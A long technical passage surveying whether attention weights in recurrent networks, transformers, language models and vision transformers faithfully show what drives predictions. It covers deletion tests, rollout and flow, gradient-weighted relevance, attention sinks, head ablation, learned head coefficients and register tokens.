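Agreement between predicted and actual score changes is a much stricter standard than a good ranking. In the "dull and boring" example, "dull" contributed −1.35 to the score, which suggests that removing it should raise the score by 1.35, but the score rose by only 0.25. Raw attention weights can't be tested this way without a rule for turning them into predictions, because a weight of 0.45 implies no particular change in the score.

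If a network never saw incomplete inputs in training, its deletion score is weak evidence for or against the faithfulness of its attention weights. This problem is probably milder for Serrano and Smith's rescaled sums, because they are still averages of hidden states that the network computed from an intact text.

The definition is easier to satisfy than it may appear. Madsen and colleagues measure the importance of an input word by masking it and recording the change in the score. This is leave-one-out importance that uses a mask the model has seen in training. It agrees by construction with the effect of masking single words, so only masking several words together would test it. Random masking in training also rarely hides exactly the most important words of a text, as a deletion test does. The definition is also of limited help to someone who already has a classifier. Madsen and colleagues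 say that fine-tuning with masks can make the inputs valid, but the explanation would then describe the fine-tuned model, which may not rely on the same words as the original.

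## Do the findings hold for transformers and large language models?

The findings hold for transformers, which also add another problem. In the small models of the 2019 tests, attention was the last step before the classifier. In a transformer, each attention weight describes one step in one layer, and much of the information passes through routes that have no attention weights. Methods that combine weights across layers partly correct for this. The ones that work best also use other information, such as gradients or the measured effect of removing text.

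### What one weight covers

Leaving out the normalisation steps, a transformer layer updates the vector at position $i$ in two stages:

$$z_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j), \qquad x_i' = z_i + \text{FFN}(z_i)$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, $f^h(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector described earlier, and FFN is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Attention weights appear only in the double sum. The residual connection carries $x_i$ forward without an attention weight, and the feed-forward network can amplify or cancel what attention added. From the second layer on, $x_j$ also mixes information from several words, so a head that puts no weight on the position of "dull" may still use the word, because an earlier layer may have copied it to another position.

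Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, found that the effect of changing attention weights depends on the task and the model. They tried the uniform-attention baseline on a wider range of tasks. With equal weights, recurrent models lost about half a percentage point of accuracy on single texts, but roughly half of their accuracy on pairs of texts, such as a passage and a question. In a pair, each word's score depends on the question as well as the word's hidden state. In a single text it depends only on the hidden state, so in their view attention is just a gate that lets some vectors through more than others. In BERT, however, shuffling the weights substantially reduced performance even on single texts.

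Transformers therefore depend on their attention weights. This doesn't mean that the weights rank words by importance, because shuffling the weights in one layer also gives later layers vectors unlike those they received in training.

### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to follow attention from the last layer back to the input. Both average the heads of each layer into one matrix $W$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ puts on every position. Both then add the residual connection as an identity matrix $I$:

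$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Suppose a transformer with two layers and one head reads "dull film", and the classifier uses the final vector at "film". In layer 1, both positions put a weight of 0.8 on "dull" and 0.2 on "film". In layer 2, "film" puts 0.2 on "dull" and 0.8 on itself, so a heat map of the last layer would show "film" as four times as important. With the residual connection, the shares are:

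| Receiving position | From "dull" | From "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "film" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, "film" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Attention rollout multiplies the shares along each path and adds the products, which is the same as multiplying the matrices. Two paths lead from the final vector back to the word "dull", one through each middle position. Their products are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so "dull" gets 0.45 and "film" gets 0.55.

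Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from the final vector to each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "dull" gets 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 and "film" gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The figures don't sum to 1 because each word's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. In deeper networks, paths to the same word share pipes, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

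To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They measured each word's leave-one-out importance by replacing it with a placeholder. The table shows the rank correlation between this importance and the classification token's attention, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

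| Layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods clearly beat the raw weights. But the raw weights of the first layer did nearly as well, so perhaps the methods helped mainly by going back to a layer where each position still represented its own word.

The improvement did not carry over well to other models. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT on 100 film-review sentences. In the last layer, the correlation with gradient importance was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout with leave-one-out importance in BERT and found correlations of 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDb.

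Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of each vector. If the attention output is much shorter than the vector it is added to, rollout greatly overstates attention's contribution. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method but interprets it only as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states change.

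Rollout is also biased towards the first token in most large language models. These models are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token therefore puts all its weight on itself in every layer, and any share that rollout passes to it stays there. If there are two tokens and the second divides its weight equally between them, the second keeps 0.75 of its share in each layer once the residual connection is included. After 32 layers it has $0.75^{32} \approx 0.0001$ left and the first token has the rest, although the second never gave the first more weight than it gave itself. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and suggested correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

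*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on decoders without much success. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention scores and observes the effect on the output. Flow required too much computation to test, because the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling a text's length multiplies it by 16.

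### Adding the prediction to the weights

Rollout gives the same map whichever class a user asks about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the class by replacing each layer's matrix with

$$\bar{A} = I + \text{mean}_h\big(\nabla A \odot R\big)^+$$

Here $\nabla A$ contains the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, $R$ contains the relevance of each weight, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means that negative results are set to zero. The final map is again the product of the matrices over all layers.

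The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to a value of 6, they get two thirds and one third of its relevance. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, but it generally doesn't where a transformer multiplies attention weights by values. At residual connections, the total stays the same, but individual relevances can become enormous and cancel each other out. Chefer and colleagues added a normalisation step to address both problems.

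*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adapts the idea to models that generate text about images, using the attention weight itself in place of $R$. For example, suppose that for "dull film" and the class "negative", the gradients of the layer-2 weights are 3 for "dull" and −1 for "film". In layer 1, they are 2 and 0.5 at the position of "film", and 0 at the position of "dull". The layer-2 row for "film" becomes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for "dull" and 1 + 0 = 1 for "film", because the negative product is set to 0. The layer-1 row for "film" becomes 1.6 and 1.1, and the row for "dull" becomes 1 and 0. Multiplying gives "dull" 0.6 × 1 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.2 and "film" 1.1. For the class "positive", the gradients have the opposite signs.

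| Method | "dull" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Gradient-weighted, for "negative" | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient-weighted, for "positive" | 0 | 1.8 |

Of the 1.8 for "film" in the last row, 1 comes from the identity matrix, which adds 1 to each position's score for itself, however little that position's vector affected the prediction. Chefer and colleagues avoid this by classifying from a special token and leaving that token out of the map. Another drawback is that setting negative values to zero prevents the map for "negative" from showing which words counted against that prediction. To see those words, one would have to draw a second map for the other class.

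The evidence for faithfulness comes mainly from images, where removing pixels in the order given by this map lowered a vision transformer's accuracy faster than removing them in rollout's order. For text, Chefer and colleagues measured only how well the map agreed with passages that people had marked in film reviews, which tests plausibility. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes their later extension of the method to models with two kinds of input and to encoder-decoder models.

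### Relevance and leave-one-out

You et al. compared two newer versions of relevance propagation with leave-one-out importance in BERT. An attention head's output is a product of weights and values, and the versions differ in how they divide the output's relevance between the two. AttnLRP gives half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values.

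In the table, the first figure for each dataset is the average correlation with leave-one-out. The second is a deletion score, the gap between removing the least important words first and removing the most important first. Higher is better for both.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDb, correlation | IMDb, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
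| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP came much closer than AttnLRP to leave-one-out on SST, even though it ignores the changes in attention weights that removing a word causes. You et al. suggest that AttnLRP did worse because its softmax rule uses the slope at the current scores, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a word entirely. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers.

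The last row shows that leave-one-out is not a reliable standard here either. On IMDb, its deletion score was less than half that of CP-LRP, probably because long reviews contain redundant evidence. A correlation of 0.26 with such a poor ranking is therefore weak evidence of whether CP-LRP is faithful. The low score for Rollout is stronger evidence that Rollout is unfaithful, because it did badly on both measures.

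AttnLRP's relevances also depend on the order of multiplication. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, AttnLRP assigns the three inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. You et al. built two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, and their AttnLRP maps correlated at only 0.79. These classifiers had no softmax, so the result applies to BERT only by analogy.

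### Attention sinks

In large language models, the most heavily weighted token is often the first one in the text, whatever it is. Dangal and Shakya (2026) observed this pattern, called an attention sink, incidentally in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They measured the weight on the token a given distance back, averaged over all layers and heads. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this average fell by 87% between distances of 5 and 95 tokens. At 100 tokens, where their sampling picked up the start of the text, it was about 29 times as high as at 95. The same ratio was about 13 in OPT-1.3B and 9 in GPT-2.

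Content has little to do with it, since sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, as *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes. The usual explanation resembles the guess about BERT's separators: a head that finds no good match still has to put its weight somewhere, and later tokens can all see the early ones. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits this account to Xiao and colleagues (2023). If it is right, a head should not need a sink when its weights can sum to less than 1. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Miller (2023) that allows this by adding a constant to the denominator of the softmax, for example

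$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{1 + \sum_s \exp(e_s)}$$

If four tokens each have a score of −3, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25. This version gives each about 0.04, so the head adds very little.

That account explains why a sink might be useful to a model, but not how it forms. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports that in Llama-2-7B, the vector at the first token becomes much longer at the same layer where the sink appears. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces such extreme values to a single layer. The shared layer suggests that the longer vector and the sink are linked, but does not prove that one causes the other.

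*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it intervenes on the model. It traces the sink to a learned bias in the queries, the way the first feed-forward layer processes the position code, and the structure of the key projection. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each of the three is absent from some other models that still have sinks, so different architectures must produce them in different ways.

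Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights can make a heat map more misleading. Suppose one head puts 0.98 of its weight on the sink and another puts 0.10 there. Rescaling multiplies the first head's other weights by 50 and the second's by only 1.1. In an average over heads, the first head would then count as much as the second, even though it is nearly inactive.

A sink can also strongly affect the output while contributing little content. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports that removing the first token can substantially degrade models that learned to rely on it. This fits the deletion formula given earlier, since removing the sink increases all the other weights. But masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several passes, lose little when their sinks are masked.

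### Shifting attention in a language model

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether shifting attention changes what a language model does. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay context across a sentence, so they added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every such token, in every layer and head. With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five positions rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

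GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but in only two runs. The methods section does not define the outcome measure for this experiment, so it is hard to judge how large these effects are.

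Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes the computation but doesn't drive it. Their intervention seems too weak to support this. Adding 2 to only one token's score would have raised its weight from 0.0113 to about 0.078. The actual increase was far smaller, probably because so many tokens received the same addition and the weights have a fixed total. They acknowledge that they checked the shift only at a distance of five tokens, so they don't know how much attention moved at the longer distances. And a model could rely heavily on its learned weights without benefiting from extra weight on prepositions.

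The problem with their second argument is that they misread one of their results. They gave models four facts about invented names, separated by filler text, and counted how often a model ranked the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention had declined by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA, so the model with the steeper decline did worse. One would expect this if attention mattered, yet they write that it runs opposite to what the decline in attention would predict. Both models did better at longer distances, where attention was lower, and this supports their view better, although the design also changed the spacing between the facts.

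### Similar weights, different outcomes

*Semantic Gravity Wells*, the study of forbidden words, shows how a plausible reading of attention can fail. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts such as a question about the capital of France with an instruction not to use the word "Paris". The model put more weight on the forbidden word than on "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes. This pattern does not distinguish the failures from the successes, so it is poor evidence for the otherwise plausible explanation that mentioning the word might have drawn the model towards it.

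To find where the outcomes diverged, the study split the forbidden word's final score into the amounts that each layer's attention and feed-forward network added. For prompts that strongly suggested the forbidden word, the last layer's figures were:

| Outcome | Added by attention | Added by feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Success | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Failure | −0.8 | +12.4 |

Attention pushed less strongly against the forbidden word in failures, although the average weights on the instruction were nearly the same. This difference must come from the vectors that the weights multiplied, or from differences in individual weights that averaging hid. Attention maps also cannot show the effect of the feed-forward network, which accounts for about 2.8 points of the 3.2-point gap between success and failure in this layer.

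An intervention gave a consistent result. The study copied the model's vector at the answer position from a run without the prohibition into the run with the prohibition, one layer at a time. When the model had obeyed the prohibition, copying the vector after the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38 on average. Swapping only a layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10. The study did not switch off individual attention heads, so one or two of them could still matter more than these figures suggest.

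### Testing heads and tracing circuits

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by intervening on whole heads instead of reading their attention weights. The simplest test sets a head's output to zero and measures the effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a variant that substitutes the head's average output, which is less likely to produce a state that never occurred in training.

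Switching off a head also changes the queries and keys of later layers, and so their attention weights. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) separates this effect from that of removing the head itself by running the model twice. The first run records all the attention weights, and the second switches off the head but reuses the recorded weights everywhere else. The results were similar to those of ordinary ablation, so changes in later attention patterns apparently mattered little in that study.

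Some interventions on attention heads have quite specific effects. Kadem and Zheng report that Basile and colleagues (2025) found heads whose outputs were associated with particular subjects. Switching off the heads associated with countries hurt answers to geography questions but not to others. Suppressing 32 heads linked to toxic language reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads did.

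These effects come from a head's whole output, which combines its weights and values, so they don't show that the word with the largest weight is the most important. Kadem and Zheng also describe backup heads that become active only when another head is switched off, so a head the model normally uses can have a small measured effect and look unnecessary.

Attention weights have a narrower but more defensible use within a traced circuit, which is a set of components that together perform one task. Wang and colleagues (2023), for example, traced the circuit GPT-2 uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. A weight shows which position a head reads from, but researchers still have to find out what the head writes and whether later components use it, and then check each step by intervening. The account of GPT-2's attention sink instead explains a large weight by tracing it back to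 the components that produce it. Both uses take much more work than drawing a heat map, and each circuit covers only one behaviour.

### Learning how much each head's weights count

A user who wants to know which sentences of a document influenced an answer can also learn from data which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call their method AT2. It gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a source $s$, such as a sentence, by

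$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's total weight on the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, they remove random sets of sources from training examples, measure how the probability of the original answer changes, and fit the scores to predict those changes. After that, scoring a new answer requires only the weights that the model computed while writing it.

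Suppose the first of two heads has a learned coefficient of 2 and the second has 0.1. The two heads give source A weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and source B weights of 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average ranks B first, with 0.4 against 0.2 for A. Weighting the heads by their learned coefficients reverses the order, with 0.61 for A and 0.27 for B, because the weights of the head that favours B add little to predicting the effect of removing a source.

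Attention heads in real models can differ in whether they put large weights on text that seems relevant to the answer. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head put large weights on the three distances mentioned in the answer. Two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the passage.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. First, they remove the $k$ highest-scoring sources and measure how much the log-probability of the answer falls. Second, they remove random sets of sources and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities. They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that run many removals for every new answer, with a fraction of the computation, even for models where averaging the weights is quite inaccurate. Using the scores to cut less important text from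 the context also improved answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset.

This is probably the strongest evidence for attention weights in language models, because it shows that they contain usable information about influence. However, a reader cannot take this information directly from a heat map. The coefficients are specific to one model, and learning them requires removal experiments. A head can have a large coefficient because its weights correlate with influence, even if the head itself does nothing important. The scores are also additive, so they cannot express that either of two sentences would have been enough on its own.

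The choice of training examples also matters. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, using up to 1,152 attention features for each image region. The method learns only from examples in which the model's final answer was correct, so its scores may be least reliable when the model is wrong, which is often when people most want an explanation.

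## Do spatial attention maps show what an image model relies on?

A bright area on an attention map may not show which part of the image the model relies on. The attention weight applies to a vector at one position in a grid, and that vector may describe much more of the image than its own square. In large vision transformers, for example, the vector for a patch of empty sky can hold information about the whole image. Attention weights are a better guide in a model that first divides the image into a few regions, where removing the regions with the largest weights harms the model's predictions most.

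### From a grid cell to a heat map

Suppose an image encoder turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, and attention gives each of the 49 vectors a weight. Software draws the map by enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph, usually smoothing it, and laying it over the picture. Each weight covers 32 × 32 pixels, so any finer shape in the map comes from the smoothing. Equal weights would be about 0.02 each. If the software shows the largest weight as white, a cell with a weight of 0.04 can look dominant even though the other cells hold 96% of the weight.

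The areas that the vectors describe also overlap. A convolutional encoder computes each vector from a neighbourhood that grows with every layer. On a 7 × 7 grid, one 5 × 5 filter combines a cell with those up to two cells away in every direction. After a second such filter, the vector at the centre depends on all 49 cells. Nearby pixels usually still have the most influence, but the map marks only the cell at the centre of each vector's neighbourhood.

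Xu and colleagues (2015) produced well-known early maps of this kind with a network that captions photographs, computing new weights for each word. Sharma, Kiros and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Action Recognition Using Visual Attention*, wrote that this network "actually looks at the respective objects". A reader can check whether the weight for "dog" falls on the dog, but as with the translation grids, this tests only plausibility.

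Xu and colleagues used both soft attention, which is the usual weighted sum, and hard attention. Hard attention picks one cell at random, using the weights as probabilities, and passes on only that cell's vector. A map of the picked cells is more informative than a soft attention map because no other cell's vector enters the network at that step, though the picked vector may still contain information about the area around its cell.

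### Correct answers with the weight on the background

Sharma and colleagues applied soft attention to short video clips of actions such as cycling and diving. For each frame, a weighted sum over a 7 × 7 grid went into a recurrent network, which predicted the action and also set the weights for the next frame:

$$l_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(W_i^\top h_{t-1})}{\sum_j \exp(W_j^\top h_{t-1})}$$

Here $l_{t,i}$ is the weight on cell $i$ of frame $t$, $W_i$ is a learned vector for that cell, and $h_{t-1}$ is the network's state after the previous frame. The formula doesn't include the cell's content in frame $t$. The network computes the weight from the earlier frames and an average of the whole clip, so a bright cell doesn't mean that the network detected anything there.

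In some clips, the background received more weight than the people, and the network still named the action correctly. Sharma and colleagues suggest that when the camera is far away, the network infers the action from its surroundings, such as a basketball court. If so, the map is faithful and the network has learned a shortcut. But the vectors for the court may also have described the players, since the areas overlap, or the recurrent state may have carried the answer over from earlier frames. In some examples, the weight was spread over the whole frame, so the players contributed too. Nobody tested the network with the court or the players covered up, so any of these explanations could be right.

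Attention also added little accuracy. On the UCF-11 dataset, the network with attention scored 85.0%, compared with 82.6% for a network that averaged the grid. On HMDB-51, the scores were 41.3% and 40.5%. As with the uniform-attention baseline, these small gains don't show that the trained network ignores its attention weights.

In two clips, changing the weights did change the prediction. One showed football on a basketball court. The network predicted "diving" when most of the weight was on the blue floor, and "volleyball spiking", also wrong, when the weights were set by hand. The other showed someone juggling a football. The network put its weight on the white lines of the pitch and predicted "tennis swinging". Setting the parameters $W_i$ to random values changed the map but not the prediction. Sharma and colleagues then adjusted only these parameters until the prediction was correct,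 and the weight moved to the player's legs.

This resembled the search for adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace ran four years later, except that the aim here was to change the prediction. For one clip, two different maps gave the same label and a third gave a different one.

### Bright patches in empty background

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token. At that size, a 224 × 224 photograph gives 196 patches. The network adds a classification token, which belongs to no part of the image, and a classifier reads that token's final vector. The usual attention map shows the weights that the classification token puts on the patches in the last layer, averaged over the heads. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) calls the idea behind this map the patch integration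 assumption: the network describes the image by a weighted average of local patch features.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that many spatial attention maps have isolated bright spots in a uniform background. They studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. In its largest version, 2.37% of the patches had output vectors with a norm, or length, above 150, while most of the others were below 100. These high-norm patches closely resembled their neighbours, so the network could discard their content without losing much information.

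To find out what the vectors contained, they trained simple linear models to recover information from one patch vector at a time.

| Task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Find the patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Reconstruct its pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Classify the image, ImageNet (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Classify the image, aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
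| Classify the image, cars (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A high-norm vector contains less information about its own patch than an ordinary vector does, and far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large networks reuse redundant patches to store global information. If the classification token uses that information, the map correctly shows which vector contributed, but a user would wrongly conclude that the patch's visible content, such as empty sky, had influenced the prediction.

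An experiment on OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, supports this account. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the model's high-norm patches to fewer than ten neurons. By copying these neurons' activity to other positions, they could move the high-norm vectors to any patch, and attention moved with them. When they moved the vectors to a blank token outside the image, one version's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, but when they switched the neurons off, it fell by about 20%. So the network needs these vectors, but their position in the image is arbitrary.

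The pattern varies between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated many of the original measurements and confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model. But in the next largest, the researchers found bright spots on the attention map at patches without high-norm vectors. They also found high-norm patches in much smaller models than the original work had suggested. In PVT, a transformer that processes the image at several scales, high-norm patches were worse than ordinary ones for classifying the image (63.5% against 69.3%). A user can't safely assume that bright background patches always hold global information, or that they never describe the background.

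### What registers change

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues trained networks with registers, extra tokens that belong to no part of the image and can store global information instead. The high-norm patches disappeared and the maps became smoother. A method that finds objects from a network's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that registers move the attention sink out of the image but don't remove it.

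The classification token's output from the last attention step now has two parts:

$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} \alpha_j v_j$$

The map shows only the weights in the first sum. If the registers have 0.8 of the weight, the patches share the remaining 0.2, but after the usual rescaling the map looks the same as if the patches had shared all the weight.

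Lappe and Giese measured how much this matters in four sizes of DINOv2. They set the last layer's attention weights on either the registers or the patches to zero and checked whether the new outputs still grouped images as the originals did. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the original grouping almost perfectly. In the two larger models, the patches alone reproduced it poorly, and in the largest, the registers alone came closer. For one photograph with a clean map, the cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the whole output was −0.009, which means the two were unrelated. Lappe and Giese note that not every image is this extreme.

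The old maps with bright spots showed where the attention weight went. A smoother map from a large model with registers may look more convincing while leaving out most of what determined the output. The registers must have gotten their information from the patches in earlier layers, so the patches did matter, but the last layer's weights can't show which ones. Even without registers, the largest model's output came mainly through the residual connection, which has no attention weights.

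A register can also receive a large weight and still contribute very little. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) finds that most sinks on registers in the largest DINOv2 model have short value vectors and therefore add almost nothing, while a minority have long ones. Lappe and Giese's test is therefore more informative than counting the weight on registers, because it includes the value vectors.

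Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, report a much larger difference between the two kinds of token. They broke the tokens' vectors down into learned features, deleted the five most active ones and measured how much the network's patch representations changed. Similarity to the original representations fell by 48% when they deleted register features and by 0.3% when they deleted high-norm patch features.

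This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Varma and colleagues used the small DINOv2 model, in which Darcet and colleagues had found no high-norm outliers, and selected the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms. Deleting the five least active register features also lowered the similarity by 47%, so the drop hardly depended on which features they deleted. They think any strong enough disturbance of the registers causes the same failure.

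Models that answer questions about images also have sinks among their image tokens. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), removing such a sink shifts its weight to the sink in the text rather than to the object the question is about. This changes the map but barely changes the answers.

Registers also fail to fix a similar-looking map, which colours each patch by how closely its vector resembles the classification token's. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) tested this map by masking input patches. Masking the highest-scoring half hardly affected accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly, whereas masking low-scoring patches caused a steep drop. The ranking was therefore close to the reverse of a faithful one. These scores are similarities, not attention weights, so the result isn't direct evidence against attention. But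 readers could easily confuse the two maps, since both are presented as showing what the classification token "looks at".

### Rollout against gradient-based maps

If raw weights are a poor guide, combining them across layers or multiplying them by gradients might help. *FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods on a vision transformer trained for five image datasets. Its "Attention" method is rollout, and it does not score raw attention separately. Grad-CAM weights a late layer's features by the gradient of the class score, and LRP is the relevance propagation method of Chefer and colleagues.

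Their own method, FocusViT, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, gives more influence to heads with large gradients, and adds up the results from the later layers. The table shows the faithfulness correlation described earlier.

| Dataset | Rollout | Grad-CAM | LRP | FocusViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Dogs | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
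| Indoor scenes | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.156 |
| Pets | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.064 |

Rollout did better than Grad-CAM on three datasets and worse on one, but all the scores are close to zero. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in the effects of removal, and even FocusViT's best score accounts for only about 2.4%. The table has no error bars, so the small differences may be noise.

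FocusViT scored highest throughout, but it chooses which layers to include by maximising a deletion or insertion score on validation images, which should help it on a related measure of faithfulness. Ali and colleagues describe the gradient as the gradient of the class score in one place and of the loss in another. The two gradients generally have opposite signs, so a map made with the loss gradient would keep evidence against the class unless the code reverses the sign.

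Gradients may still remove the bright background spots. *DEX-AR* (2026) compares raw attention with a gradient-based map for models that generate text about images, and finds the spots only in raw attention. It concludes that the spots do not cause the model to produce words such as "cat". But the comparison was made by eye, and a small gradient shows only that a very small change in the attention weight would have little effect. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that removing the stored information altogether can do considerable harm.

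### A model with seven regions

The most favourable result for spatial attention comes from a different design. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans, 2026) classifies photographs by composition, with categories such as "perspective" and "centered single shape". An encoder first groups the image's features into seven slots, each representing one region, such as a person. A graph attention network then assigns weights between the regions, and a small classifier predicts the category.

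They define a region's importance as its total outgoing attention,

$$\text{importance}(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{7} A_{ij}$$

and describe $A_{ij}$ as the weight that region $i$ assigns to region $j$. In a standard graph attention network those weights sum to 1, which would give every region the same importance. The formula makes sense if $A_{ij}$ is instead the weight that region $j$ gives to region $i$, so that importance measures how much a region influences the others. This is presumably what they computed, because the scores did differ.

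For the deletion test, they replaced the slots' vectors with zeros one at a time and recorded the average drop in the probabilities of the categories the model originally predicted. Removing the highest-weighted region first lowered the probabilities by 0.180, compared with 0.037 for a random region. Removing regions from the lowest weight upwards had little effect until most were gone. Over the whole curve, highest-first removal did the most damage and lowest-first the least, with random removal in between, as expected of a faithful ranking. The area between the highest-first and random curves was 0.145, and the area between the random and lowest-first curves was 0.104.

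The first result is more impressive when compared with random removal. If removing one of the seven regions at random causes an average drop of 0.037 and removing the top region causes a drop of 0.180, removing one of the other six must cause an average drop of only about 0.013. The top region also doesn't explain everything, since Behrad and colleagues got an F1 score of 80.4% with all seven regions, 73.8% with only the three highest-weighted, and 36.9% with only the three lowest.

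Several features of this design probably help. There are only seven items to rank, so few are unimportant ones whose order is mostly noise. The slots compete for parts of the image, so an object is less likely to be spread over many interchangeable vectors. The attention is also close to the output, with no long stack of layers after it and no registers to carry information past the regions. Many composition categories also depend on how regions relate to one another, so unequal weights should help the network classify them.

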